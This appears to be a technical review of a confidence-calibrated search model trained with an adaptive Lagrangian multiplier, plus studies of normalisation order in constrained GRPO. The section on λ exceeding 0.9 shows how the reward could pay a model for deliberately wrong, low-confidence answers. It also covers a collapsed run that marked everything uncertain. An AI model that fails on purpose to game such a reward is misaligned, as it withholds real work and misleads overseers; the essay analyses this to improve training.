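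With the same numbers, an additive update would take λ past 0.1 in four steps. The multiplicative update changes λ very slowly while it is small, so early training mostly rewards correctness, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can magnify small differences. It also keeps λ above zero without a separate rule. The method only has to update one number per step, so it adds almost no computation, as *SafeWork-R1* notes.

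The multiplier λ can rise much faster than it can fall, because reliability can be as much as 0.9 below the target but only 0.1 above it. At zero reliability, λ grows tenfold in about 26 steps, while at perfect reliability it shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth. If λ overshoots, the model will therefore train under too large a weight for a long time.

Overshooting is a known weakness of such updates. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the usual multiplier to a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors. It adds terms for the current error and its rate of change, which damp the swings. The Deliberative Searcher's update uses only the sum, since the logarithm of λ is its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of all past shortfalls.

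### What happens if λ passes 0.9

When λ is above 0.9, a wrong answer marked uncertain gets a higher reward than a correct one marked uncertain, because 0.1 + λ is then greater than 1. This too follows from the formula alone. If the model assigns an answer a less than even chance of being right, and so would mark it uncertain anyway, it can get a higher expected reward by replacing it with an answer that is sure to be wrong.

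When the model's probability p of answering correctly is above 50%, answering wrongly on purpose increases its expected reward only if λ is larger still, above 0.9p/(1 − p). This threshold is about 1.7 when p is 65% and 8.1 when p is 90%. So as λ grows, the model gains from deliberate errors on the hardest questions first and then on easier ones.

A model can always satisfy the constraint, because answering every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 gives perfect reliability. But a policy that satisfies it may be useless. For example, if a model has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly and can't tell which of its answers are correct, the best policy that satisfies the constraint gives deliberately wrong, low-confidence answers to about 71% of questions and tries its best on the other 29%, for an accuracy of under 19%.

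It is unclear whether λ passed 0.9 in practice. It would pass 0.9 after 180 steps if reliability stayed at 0.65, and within 100 steps only if reliability averaged less than 0.45. Yin and colleagues plot λ and describe it as rising around step 100, but their text gives no values. The number of steps in the full run is also unknown. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that they did not report how many examples each dataset split contained.

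The finished models do not appear to have learned to fail on purpose, since they were more accurate than untrained models that received the same documents. But the risk would grow in a longer run if reliability stayed below the target, because λ would keep rising. A developer who reused this reward could cap λ below 0.9, as Tessler and colleagues' method allows.

### The training setup

The base models are a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and models from the Qwen2.5-VL series, which can also process images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested all of them only on text. They trained each model using GRPO with five rollouts per question, a batch size of 256 and a single pass through the training data. If the batch size counts questions, each step uses 1,280 rollouts. The learning rate is 10⁻⁶, and responses can be up to 8,192 tokens long.

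Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 160 processor-hours. Training at the 70-billion-parameter scale took about 60 hours on 64 A100s, or 24 times as many processor-hours. Yin and colleagues point out that a university laboratory could afford the smaller run.

The 20 hours may not cover all of the model's training. In *SafeWork-R1*, the search stage comes after supervised training on worked reasoning and several rounds of reinforcement learning for general ability, safety and shorter reasoning. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models in *SafeWork-R1* have the same scores as the Deliberative Searcher's on the four benchmarks that the two papers share, which suggests that they are the same models. If so, a laboratory that ran only the final stage on the plain Qwen model might get different results.

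### The comparison with a fixed weight

To test whether the adaptive multiplier was necessary, Yin and colleagues trained a second model with λ fixed at 0.1 and the other GRPO settings unchanged. The fixed-weight model collapsed around step 100 and gave every answer low confidence from then on. The adaptive run was also unsettled around that step, as accuracy levelled off and λ rose, but it recovered and kept using both high and low confidence scores.

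Yin and colleagues describe the collapse as a trivial way to satisfy the reliability objective. This is an odd solution because a model that never expresses certainty counts as reliable only when it is wrong. At 40% accuracy, its reliability is 0.60, well short of the target, and any gain in accuracy would lower it. At λ = 0.1, as at any other value, marking an answer as certain increases the expected reward if the answer has more than a one-half chance of being correct. The collapsed model would therefore get a higher reward by marking as certain the questions it usually gets right.

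More likely, the model learned to mark every answer as uncertain before it learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When accuracy is 40%, marking everything as uncertain gives a reliability of 0.60, while marking everything as certain gives only 0.40. Once the model has this habit, training provides few examples that could undo it. If the model expresses certainty in 1% of its rollouts, only about 5% of groups of five will contain such a rollout for GRPO to compare with the others.

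A growing λ could help the model stop marking every answer as uncertain. Take a group with one correct certain answer, one correct uncertain answer, two wrong uncertain answers and one wrong certain answer. At λ = 0.1, the two correct answers have advantages of +1.33 and +1.10, so training reinforces both about equally. At λ = 0.9, the advantages are +1.58 and 0, so training reinforces only the certain one. As long as a model marks everything as uncertain and has 40% accuracy, the adaptive update raises λ by about 3% per step, which strengthens the pressure towards certain correct answers, whereas a fixed weight would keep that pressure constant. This account fits what Yin and colleagues report, but they didn't test it separately.

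In the experiment, the adaptive method worked where a plausible fixed weight of 0.1 failed. This doesn't show that every fixed weight would fail, since 0.1 may have been a bad choice. Yin and colleagues accept that some fixed weights may work well for a particular model, but they argue that finding one takes a lot of compute and that the best value often fails on another model. The experiment doesn't test either claim because it compares the adaptive method with only one fixed weight.

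The adaptive run also started with a lower λ of 0.01, a tenth of the fixed weight. If its reliability was between 0.5 and 0.65, λ took roughly 58 to 92 steps to reach 0.1. The adaptive run may therefore have put less weight on reliability than the fixed run for most of the time before the collapse. The benefit could have come from letting the model learn to answer before giving more weight to its confidence. Training with a weight that rises from 0.01 on a preset schedule, with no constraint or measurement of reliability, would test that explanation.

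Yin and colleagues also don't report repeated runs. Reinforcement learning can give different results from different random seeds, so a collapse in one run might not happen in the next. The checklist refers readers to the paper's results section for error bars or run counts, but that section gives neither.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns simulated navigation and robot control, shows how to make a fuller comparison. It tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks, discards those that clearly reduce the reward, and uses the one with the fewest violations among the rest as the baseline. An adaptive method that beats this baseline has outperformed a carefully chosen fixed multiplier.

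The same sweep gives some support to the argument that a fixed weight transfers less well. The largest multiplier that kept the average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two, so a weight chosen in one environment could be far too large in another. Yin and colleagues used the same multiplier settings for their 7-, 70- and 72-billion-parameter models and report consistent results without adjusting them. To show that a fixed weight transfers less well, they would need to tune one on the smallest model and then train the two larger models with it.

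## How much of the Deliberative Searcher's gain is better judgement of its own answers?

The Deliberative Searcher gives far fewer confident wrong answers than comparable search models. The published results suggest that this is mostly because it expresses certainty less often, rather than because it is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter model marks only about one answer in seven as certain, and its labels are only slightly more reliable than giving every answer in a benchmark the same label. The 72-billion-parameter model shows clearer signs that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

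### Results on five benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested their models on five sets of questions. Three of them, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, resemble the training questions and require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The other two, GAIA and xbench-deepsearch, are out-of-distribution tests in which the model searches the live web through Google. All the models had the same search tools, and a separate language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

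Each cell below gives accuracy, reliability and the false-certain rate, in that order.

| | R1-Searcher-7B | Deliberative Searcher-7B | Deliberative Searcher-72B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.57 / 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.67 / 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.16 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.48 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.59 / 0.03 | 0.64 / 0.73 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.89 / 0.08 |
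| MuSiQue | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.74 / 0.02 | 0.37 / 0.71 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.57 / 0.42 |
| GAIA | 0.20 / 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.78 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.74 / 0.26 |
| xbench-deepsearch | 0.17 / 0.36 / 0.63 | 0.15 / 0.86 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.77 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.71 / 0.29 |
| Average | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.75 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.75 / 0.24 |

R1-Searcher-7B is another group's search model, trained without a reward for stating its confidence well. It is the most accurate of the four 7-billion-parameter baselines, and it is the baseline for the paper's main claim, that the false-certain rate fell from 54% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had the highest average accuracy in the comparison.

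Average reliability is 0.75 for both sizes of the Deliberative Searcher, well below the 0.9 target used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model comes closest to the target on GAIA, where it gets only 15% of the questions right. But at that accuracy, marking every answer uncertain would already give a reliability of 0.85.

### Where the confident answers went

Yin and colleagues don't publish the share of answers in each of the four outcomes, but it can be worked out from their three figures. Let A be accuracy, R reliability and F the false-certain rate. Then:

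wrong and uncertain = 1 − A − F

correct and certain = R + A + F − 1

correct but uncertain = 1 − R − F

coverage (all certain answers, right or wrong) = R + A + 2F − 1

The results in percent are:

| Model and benchmark | Correct, certain | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, uncertain | Wrong, certain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HotpotQA | 32 | 30 | 33 | 5 | 37 |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17 | 38 | 42 | 3 | 20 |
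| 7B, MuSiQue | 5 | 24 | 69 | 2 | 7 |
| 7B, GAIA | 5 | 10 | 84 | 1 | 6 |
| 7B, xbench-deepsearch | 2 | 13 | 84 | 1 | 3 |
| 72B, HotpotQA | 53 | 14 | 23 | 10 | 63 |
| 72B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41 | 23 | 32 | 4 | 45 |
| 72B, MuSiQue | 22 | 15 | 49 | 14 | 36 |
| 72B, GAIA | 19 | 16 | 59 | 6 | 25 |
| 72B, xbench-deepsearch | 21 | 14 | 56 | 9 | 30 |

These figures are approximate because the published ones have only two decimal places. Coverage can be off by up to two percentage points, so the 3% on xbench-deepsearch could be from 1% to 5%. The baseline row for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B on GAIA is also slightly inconsistent. Its accuracy of 0.18 and false-certain rate of 0.84 add up to 1.02, but the true sum can't exceed 1, and rounding could raise it only to 1.01.

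On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter Deliberative Searcher and R1-Searcher-7B have almost the same reliability, 0.65 and 0.64. The Deliberative Searcher's false-certain rate is 30 points lower, but its share of correct answers marked uncertain is 29 points higher (30% compared with 1%). These differences nearly cancel out, so they aren't evidence of better judgement, though many users would welcome them because a confident error usually does more harm than a correct answer marked uncertain.

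Caution can be separated from judgement by comparing the model's results with what it would get if it marked the same number of answers as certain but chose them at random. On HotpotQA, it marks 37% of its answers as certain and gets 38% wrong, so random labels would give a false-certain rate of about 14%. The actual rate is 5%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, random labels would give about 7%, and the actual rate is 2%. Almost all of the reduction from R1-Searcher's 54% could therefore be achieved without knowing which answers in a benchmark are right. For the 72-billion-parameter model, random labels would give 19%, and the actual rate is 9%.

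The labels are still informative. On HotpotQA, about 86% of the smaller model's certain answers are right, compared with 48% of its uncertain ones. The model also labels fewer answers certain as questions get harder. Its coverage falls from 37% on HotpotQA, where it is right 62% of the time, to below 10% on the three sets where it is right less than 30% of the time.

### Two policies that need no judgement

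A model can score well on reliability without examining its answers, so the score needs a baseline. Marking every answer certain gives a reliability of A, and marking every answer uncertain gives 1 − A. For each benchmark, the table compares each model's reliability with that of the better policy and shows the gain in brackets.

| | Deliberative Searcher-7B | Deliberative Searcher-72B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
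|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.65 vs 0.62 (+0.03) | 0.76 vs 0.67 (+0.09) | 0.83 vs 0.73 (+0.10) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.59 vs 0.55 (+0.04) | 0.73 vs 0.64 (+0.09) | 0.89 vs 0.61 (+0.28) |
| MuSiQue | 0.74 vs 0.71 (+0.03) | 0.71 vs 0.63 (+0.08) | 0.57 vs 0.56 (+0.01) |
| GAIA | 0.89 vs 0.85 (+0.04) | 0.78 vs 0.65 (+0.13) | 0.74 vs 0.53 (+0.21) |
| xbench-deepsearch | 0.86 vs 0.85 (+0.01) | 0.77 vs 0.65 (+0.12) | 0.71 vs 0.53 (+0.18) |

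The 7-billion-parameter model gains 0.01 to 0.04 and the 72-billion-parameter model 0.08 to 0.13. Rounding could change any of these by 0.01, so the smaller model's gain on xbench-deepsearch may be zero. The paper does not report the size of the test sets, but if xbench-deepsearch had 100 questions, a difference of 0.01 would be one question.

The smaller model's gain on HotpotQA is only 0.03, even though its certain answers are much more accurate than its uncertain ones. Compared with marking every answer certain, it correctly labels the 33% of answers that are wrong and uncertain but mislabels the 30% that are correct and uncertain, and the gain is the difference. The model may not be able to do better with the information it has. The training reward favours "certain" only when an answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, and 48% of the uncertain answers are right, so "uncertain"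 is the correct label under that reward if the model can't tell them apart.

This comparison is harsh on the Deliberative Searcher because it assumes the better policy for each benchmark, which is "always certain" on HotpotQA and "always uncertain" on MuSiQue. Choosing between them requires knowing the model's accuracy in advance. Marking every answer uncertain on all five benchmarks would give the smaller model an average reliability of 0.65, so its actual 0.75 is a gain of 0.10. The same policy would give the larger model 0.52, so its gain is 0.23. The smaller model's skill therefore lies more in recognising which kinds of question it tends to get right than in picking out the right answers within each kind.

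Claude Sonnet 4, which did not have this training, gains more than the 72-billion-parameter model on four of the five benchmarks. It almost never marks a correct answer uncertain, but it is much too confident on MuSiQue, where 42% of its answers are wrong but marked certain. Average reliability alone doesn't show how differently the three models behave. It is 0.75 for all of them, although Claude marks about 78% of its answers as certain, the larger Deliberative Searcher 40% and the smaller one 15%.

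The gains also depend on the base model. Yin and colleagues trained a third model from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek base. Its average reliability and false-certain rate are the same as the 72-billion-parameter model's. The DeepSeek model gains 0.11 on HotpotQA, but its reliability of 0.80 on xbench-deepsearch is below the 0.82 it would get by marking everything uncertain. Changing the reward made less difference. The continuous variant, whose formula, 1 − |y − c|, favours extreme scores, gave the smallest model an average reliability of 0.74 and a false-certain rate of 3%.

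### The test with identical documents

Better search could explain some of the improvement, since a model that finds the right document has more reason to be confident. To rule this out, Yin and colleagues gave untrained Qwen2.5-VL models the documents that the Deliberative Searcher had retrieved for each question. Any remaining difference would come from how the models used the documents and stated their confidence.

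| Accuracy / reliability / false-certain rate | Questions like those in training | Out-of-distribution questions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Searcher-7B | 0.49 / 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.88 / 0.01 |
| Untrained 7B, same documents | 0.34 / 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.39 / 0.60 |
| Deliberative Searcher-72B | 0.56 / 0.73 / 0.09 | 0.35 / 0.78 / 0.07 |
| Untrained 72B, same documents | 0.47 / 0.74 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.70 / 0.29 |

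Both trained models were more accurate than their untrained counterparts, so training improved how they read. Yin and colleagues also conclude that good calibration requires explicit training, not just a larger model. The false-certain rates support this, since the untrained 72-billion-parameter model gave confident wrong answers to 23% of familiar questions and 29% of unfamiliar ones.

Reliability on the familiar questions is weaker evidence of better judgement. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 before training and 0.73 after. Training lowered the false-certain rate by 14 points but raised the share of correct answers marked uncertain by 15 points, from 3% to 18%, so the two changes again nearly offset each other. On the out-of-distribution questions, reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but the untrained model would have reached 0.76 by marking every answer uncertain.

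The untrained models also give scores from 0 to 10, so Yin and colleagues could raise the cut-off for "certain" from 5 to 8 or 9, until an untrained model expressed certainty as often as the trained one. If the untrained model's false-certain rate was still higher, the trained model would be better at choosing which answers to trust. If the rates matched, a stricter cut-off could have replaced that part of the training.

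### Confidence as a weight in voting

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the scores are informative. A common way to improve accuracy is to let a model attempt a question several times and choose the most frequent answer. Yin and colleagues instead add up the confidence scores for each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts give "Seoul" with scores of 2, 2 and 3, and two give "Daegu" with scores of 8 and 7. Majority voting chooses "Seoul", but weighted voting chooses "Daegu" because its scores total 15 against 7 for "Seoul".

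| Accuracy | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 16 attempts | 0.532 | 0.611 |
| Weighted vote, 16 attempts | 0.551 | 0.620 |

Weighting can help only if the scores differ between attempts at the same question, because both methods choose the same answer when every attempt has the same non-zero score. So if the improvement is real, the model's scores sometimes reflect which of its attempts went better, not just how hard the question is.

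The effect is small, though, at 1.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. Without the number of questions, it's hard to judge whether 0.9 points is more than noise. The larger model needed only 4 weighted attempts to match a majority vote over 16, and the smaller one beat its 16-attempt majority with 6. But extra attempts add little accuracy in this range, so even a slight advantage can save many of them. The larger model's weighted vote improves only from 0.611 with 4 attempts to 0.620 with 16. Weighting also breaks ties, which are common when there are few attempts.

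Yin and colleagues didn't run the same vote with an untrained model. In 2025, Taubenfeld and colleagues had already proposed weighting votes by a model's stated confidence, so the benefit may not depend on constrained training.

### How unfamiliar were the unfamiliar questions?

Yin and colleagues take the wider reliability gap between their models and the baselines on GAIA and xbench-deepsearch as a sign of genuine awareness of uncertainty rather than memorised patterns of confidence. But accuracy also falls on these sets, which makes a model that marks nearly everything uncertain more reliable and a confident model less reliable. The gap would therefore widen even if neither model adjusted its confidence for unfamiliar questions. A better test would use unfamiliar questions that the model usually gets right, because marking nearly everything uncertain would then lower its reliability.

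The claim also depends on the models' earlier training. Yin and colleagues give HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as the training data. But if the models are the ones in *SafeWork-R1*, as their matching scores suggest, they had already been trained on other material in earlier stages. GAIA and xbench-deepsearch would then be new to the search stage but not necessarily to the models' training as a whole.

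### The missing twin

None of these comparisons includes a version of the Deliberative Searcher trained for accuracy alone, with the same base model, data and prompt. R1-Searcher and the other search baselines were trained differently, and the untrained Qwen models had no reinforcement learning for search. The fixed-weight run that collapsed also rewarded reliability. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the change came from the reliability constraint and how much from learning to search and read.

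An otherwise identical model trained only for accuracy would probably have been overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model without search, with search through prompting alone, and with search after training for correctness. On HotpotQA questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, its average confidence was 0.859, 0.911 and 0.967, respectively. The Deliberative Searcher's low false-certain rate is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of learning to search.

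Xuan and colleagues also trained two matched models, one with the ordinary Search-R1 reward and one with a reward for good confidence instead of a constraint. The second reward was always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, and greater confidence increased both the reward for correct answers and the penalty for wrong ones. The team measured judgement with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores can't separate correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Making the model more cautious about everything doesn't change AUROC if the order of the scores stays the same.

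For the 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, the confidence reward raised AUROC from 0.551 to 0.641, while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.8%. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.837 with accuracy almost unchanged. Training can therefore improve a search model's judgement of its own answers, although that judgement remained far from perfect. However, a model can also raise its AUROC by answering badly in ways that are easy to recognise. With a different confidence reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.941 on one set, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

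*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to the Deliberative Searcher's. This reward in effect adds the model's confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, high confidence raises the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, the same cut-off as in the Deliberative Searcher. The reward's weight rises on a preset schedule, with no constraint or multiplier. Xu and colleagues compared it with correctness training on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging results over eight question sets. They also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence scores after training without changing the answers.

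| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness training | 0.370 | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| The same model, temperature scaling | 0.370 | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| DualStake | 0.375 | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Temperature scaling achieved a lower calibration error than DualStake but left the model almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yin and colleagues report neither AUROC nor a twin, so their results don't rule out that the smaller Deliberative Searcher mostly learned to lower its scores. Better judgement is still plausible, because DualStake's similar reward produced it in a model of the same size.

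Some of that improvement may come from expressing information that the model already has. In a model without calibration training, Xu and colleagues found that the final confidence score was nearly useless, because the model gave "9" a probability of 0.57 whether its answer was right or wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The classifier did better with activations from when the model stated its confidence after the last search than with activations from when it gave its final score. The Deliberative Searcher also states its confidence at that earlier point, but its reward doesn't take that statement into account. Xu and colleagues' reward uses both the earlier confidence and the final one.

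## How should constraints be combined with group-relative training?

GRPO compares each rollout with others for the same question and divides by the spread of their scores. This division can interfere with a constraint if training adds the penalty to the reward first. On some questions, a penalty with a tiny weight can then act at full strength, and so can a reward whose weight the multipliers have reduced almost to zero. Girgis and colleagues, who analysed this problem for constrained training in early 2026, recommend normalising the reward and each cost separately before adding them. That order did better in their tests on a gridworld, simulated driving and school mathematics. The Deliberative Searcher adds them before normalising, and Yin and colleagues did not measure what difference this made.

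### Two orders, two advantages

Suppose a search model gets a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and a cost C of 1 for running more searches than allowed, with weights λ_R and λ_C. Adding first means giving each rollout i a combined score S and putting that score through the usual GRPO formula:

Sᵢ = λ_R · Rᵢ − λ_C · Cᵢ

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / σ_S

Normalising first means applying the formula to the reward and the cost separately, then combining the results:

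Aᵢ = λ_R · (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / σ_R − λ_C · (Cᵢ − mean(C)) / σ_C

Here σ_S, σ_R and σ_C are standard deviations within the group. Girgis and colleagues call the two methods "scalarized rewards" and "scalarized advantages".

Take a group of five rollouts with both weights at 0.5. Two answers are correct, but the first of them took too many searches.

| Rollout | Reward | Violation | Combined score | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
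|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.16 |

Adding first treats the correct answer that broke the limit exactly like the three wrong answers. Normalising first discourages it more than twice as strongly as the wrong ones. Girgis and colleagues explain the difference by rewriting the adding-first advantage as a weighted sum of the two normalised parts. The weights in that sum are no longer λ_R and λ_C but:

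effective λ_R = λ_R · σ_R / σ_S

effective λ_C = λ_C · σ_C / σ_S

In this group, σ_R is 0.49, σ_C is 0.4 and σ_S is 0.2, so the nominal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 1.22 and 1.00.

Because σ_S depends on both weights, changing one changes the effect of the other. If λ_C doubles to 1 while λ_R stays at 0.5, σ_S rises to 0.32. The effective weight on the cost then rises only from 1.00 to 1.26, and the effective weight on the reward falls from 1.22 to 0.77. Normalising first would instead double the weight on the cost and leave the weight on the reward unchanged.

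This doesn't make adding first wrong within a single group. Dividing every score by the same number keeps their proportions the same, and the tie in the table follows from the chosen weights, because a correct answer that breaks the limit earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as a wrong answer. Normalising first breaks the tie because violations vary less than correctness in this group, so they are divided by a smaller number and count for more. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, so results such as zero duality gap don't automatically apply to it. The stronger argument against adding first comes from comparing groups.

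### When every rollout has the same cost

If all or none of the rollouts in a group break the limit, σ_C is zero and the normalised cost is zero divided by zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, so that a cost shared by all rollouts contributes nothing. *Decomposer* (2026) does this in training a model to turn symbolic music into programs. Adding the cost to the reward before normalising also ignores a shared cost, because subtracting the mean removes it. With either order, the model learns nothing about the constraint from such a group, even if every rollout violated it. The multiplier still rises, because it depends on the average over the whole batch, but the increase affects the model only through groups with mixed outcomes.

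In such a group, adding first makes σ_S equal to λ_R · σ_R, so λ_R cancels out of the advantage. Normalising first leaves the advantage proportional to λ_R. For the earlier rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, now with no violations, adding first gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82, whether λ_R is 0.5 or 0.01. Normalising first gives +0.61 and −0.41 when λ_R is 0.5, and about +0.012 and −0.008 when it is 0.01.

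If the reward and costs are added before normalizing, the reward still acts at full strength in any group whose rollouts all have the same costs, even after the multipliers have moved nearly all the weight to a violated constraint. Likewise, in a group where every rollout earns the same reward, a single cost with any nonzero weight acts at full strength.

Normalising first causes its own distortion by giving rare violations more weight. If one rollout in a group of 16 breaks the rule, its normalised cost is √15, or about 3.9. If eight break it, each has a normalised cost of 1. This may suit a developer who wants to remove the last few violations, but the extra emphasis doesn't come from the weights the developer set.

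### Costs that answer yes or no

Girgis and colleagues use binary costs, 1 for breaking a rule and 0 for keeping it, so each threshold limits how often a rule may be broken. For example, "at most 5% of rollouts may use more than ten searches" becomes a limit of 0.05 on the average cost. The Deliberative Searcher's reliability score is also binary, so its target of 0.9 can be read as 90%.

Yes-or-no costs also suit normalisation. With continuous costs, five rollouts scoring between 0.300 and 0.301 would get advantages as large as five scoring between 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. With yes-or-no costs, any difference within a group means some rollouts broke the rule and others didn't. The drawback is that near misses get no credit, so a model that cuts its searches from forty to eleven but is still over the limit has the same cost as before.

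The weights themselves come from adjustable numbers z, one for the reward and one for each constraint. With a single constraint:

λ_C = exp(z_C) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z_C))

λ_R = 1 − λ_C

The ordinary multiplier corresponds to the ratio λ_C / λ_R, so a weight of 0.5 on the constraint is a multiplier of 1, and a weight of 0.9 is a multiplier of 9. Raising the weight on one constraint lowers the other weights, so the constraints still interfere somewhat whether the signals are normalised before or after they are added. Capping the weights matters more when normalising first, because an uncapped multiplier of 10 would make the cost's advantages ten times as large. When adding first, dividing by σ_S already limits the size of the updates.

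### A gridworld, a driving simulator and school mathematics

In the gridworld, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a goal while avoiding lava, which covers a fifth of the tiles. Its battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and the agent can stand still to recharge. Entering lava and letting the battery fall below 10% each incur a cost with a limit of 0.01. Girgis and colleagues trained each version on 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

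Adding the reward and penalties before normalising pushed both violation rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, although the learned multipliers were small. Normalising each before adding was more stable across seeds and let the rates rise towards their limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed. In a separate test with fixed weights, adding first cut visits to lava almost to the minimum with a lava weight of only 0.01, while normalising first reduced them gradually as the weight rose. This may be because normalising after adding cancels the lava weight whenever all eight episodes in a group earn the same reward, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

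The driving experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark in which a model plans four seconds of driving at a time. Girgis and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter model that could read images, trained it to imitate recorded driving, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes in groups of 16. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. The constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The test had 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones, many of which started the car in a bad position. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a serious violation sets a scene's score to 0.

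| | In drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Hand-chosen weights, adding first | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Hand-chosen weights, normalising first | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
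| Constraints, adding first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, normalising first | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraints, PPO | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising before adding scored higher than adding first, with both hand-chosen weights and constraints. On the real scenes, the constraints mattered more than the order, since constrained training with adding first beat hand-chosen weights with normalising first by 0.12. The constrained version of PPO did best on the synthetic scenes. Better compliance also reduced progress, with the constrained model that normalised first making less progress than it had before reinforcement learning. That model stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of real test scenes, short of the 99% target.

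The training curves show the multiplier losing influence when rewards are added before they are normalised. The weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet compliance never reached 99% and progress kept improving for much of the run. When rewards were normalised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell. This again fits the explanation that the weights cancel when rewards are added first, since a reward with almost no weight would still act at full strength in every group whose 16 plans all complied.

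For mathematics, Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They made brevity the main reward and used correctness, the required format and a whole-number answer as constraints. They lowered the correctness threshold for the smaller models so that those models could meet it. GDPO, one of the comparison methods, normalises first but uses fixed weights.

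| Correctness (average length in tokens) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in training | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Constraints, adding first | 0.640 (247) | 0.751 (335) | 0.731 (120) |
| Constraints, normalising first | 0.712 (293) | 0.802 (350) | 0.887 (257) |
| Fixed weights, GDPO | 0.629 (297) | 0.770 (330) | 0.768 (127) |
| Constraints, PPO | 0.604 (347) | 0.642 (753) | 0.891 (328) |

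Normalising first gave more correct answers than adding first at every model size, and the gap was widest for the largest model, at 16 points. The 7-billion-parameter model trained by adding first wrote answers less than half as long, so the training appears to have shortened answers at the expense of correctness. A stronger model will more often get every attempt in a group right, and then the attempts differ only in length.

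Every correctness figure in the table is below its threshold. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the thresholds on the training questions, and they call the shift on test questions small. But correctness fell from at least 90% to 80% for the 3-billion-parameter model that normalised first, and from at least 95% to 73% for the largest model that added first. So a constraint met in training can fail on new questions of the same kind. The driving and mathematics results are also single figures with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

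### Evidence from tool use and search

The closest tests on language models with tools use fixed weights rather than a multiplier that changes during training, so they show only the effect of the order in which rewards are normalised and combined. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for the required format and another for making the right call. Normalising each reward before combining them raised average accuracy over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model. GDPO also rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch, which limits the size of the updates without giving each group its own weights.

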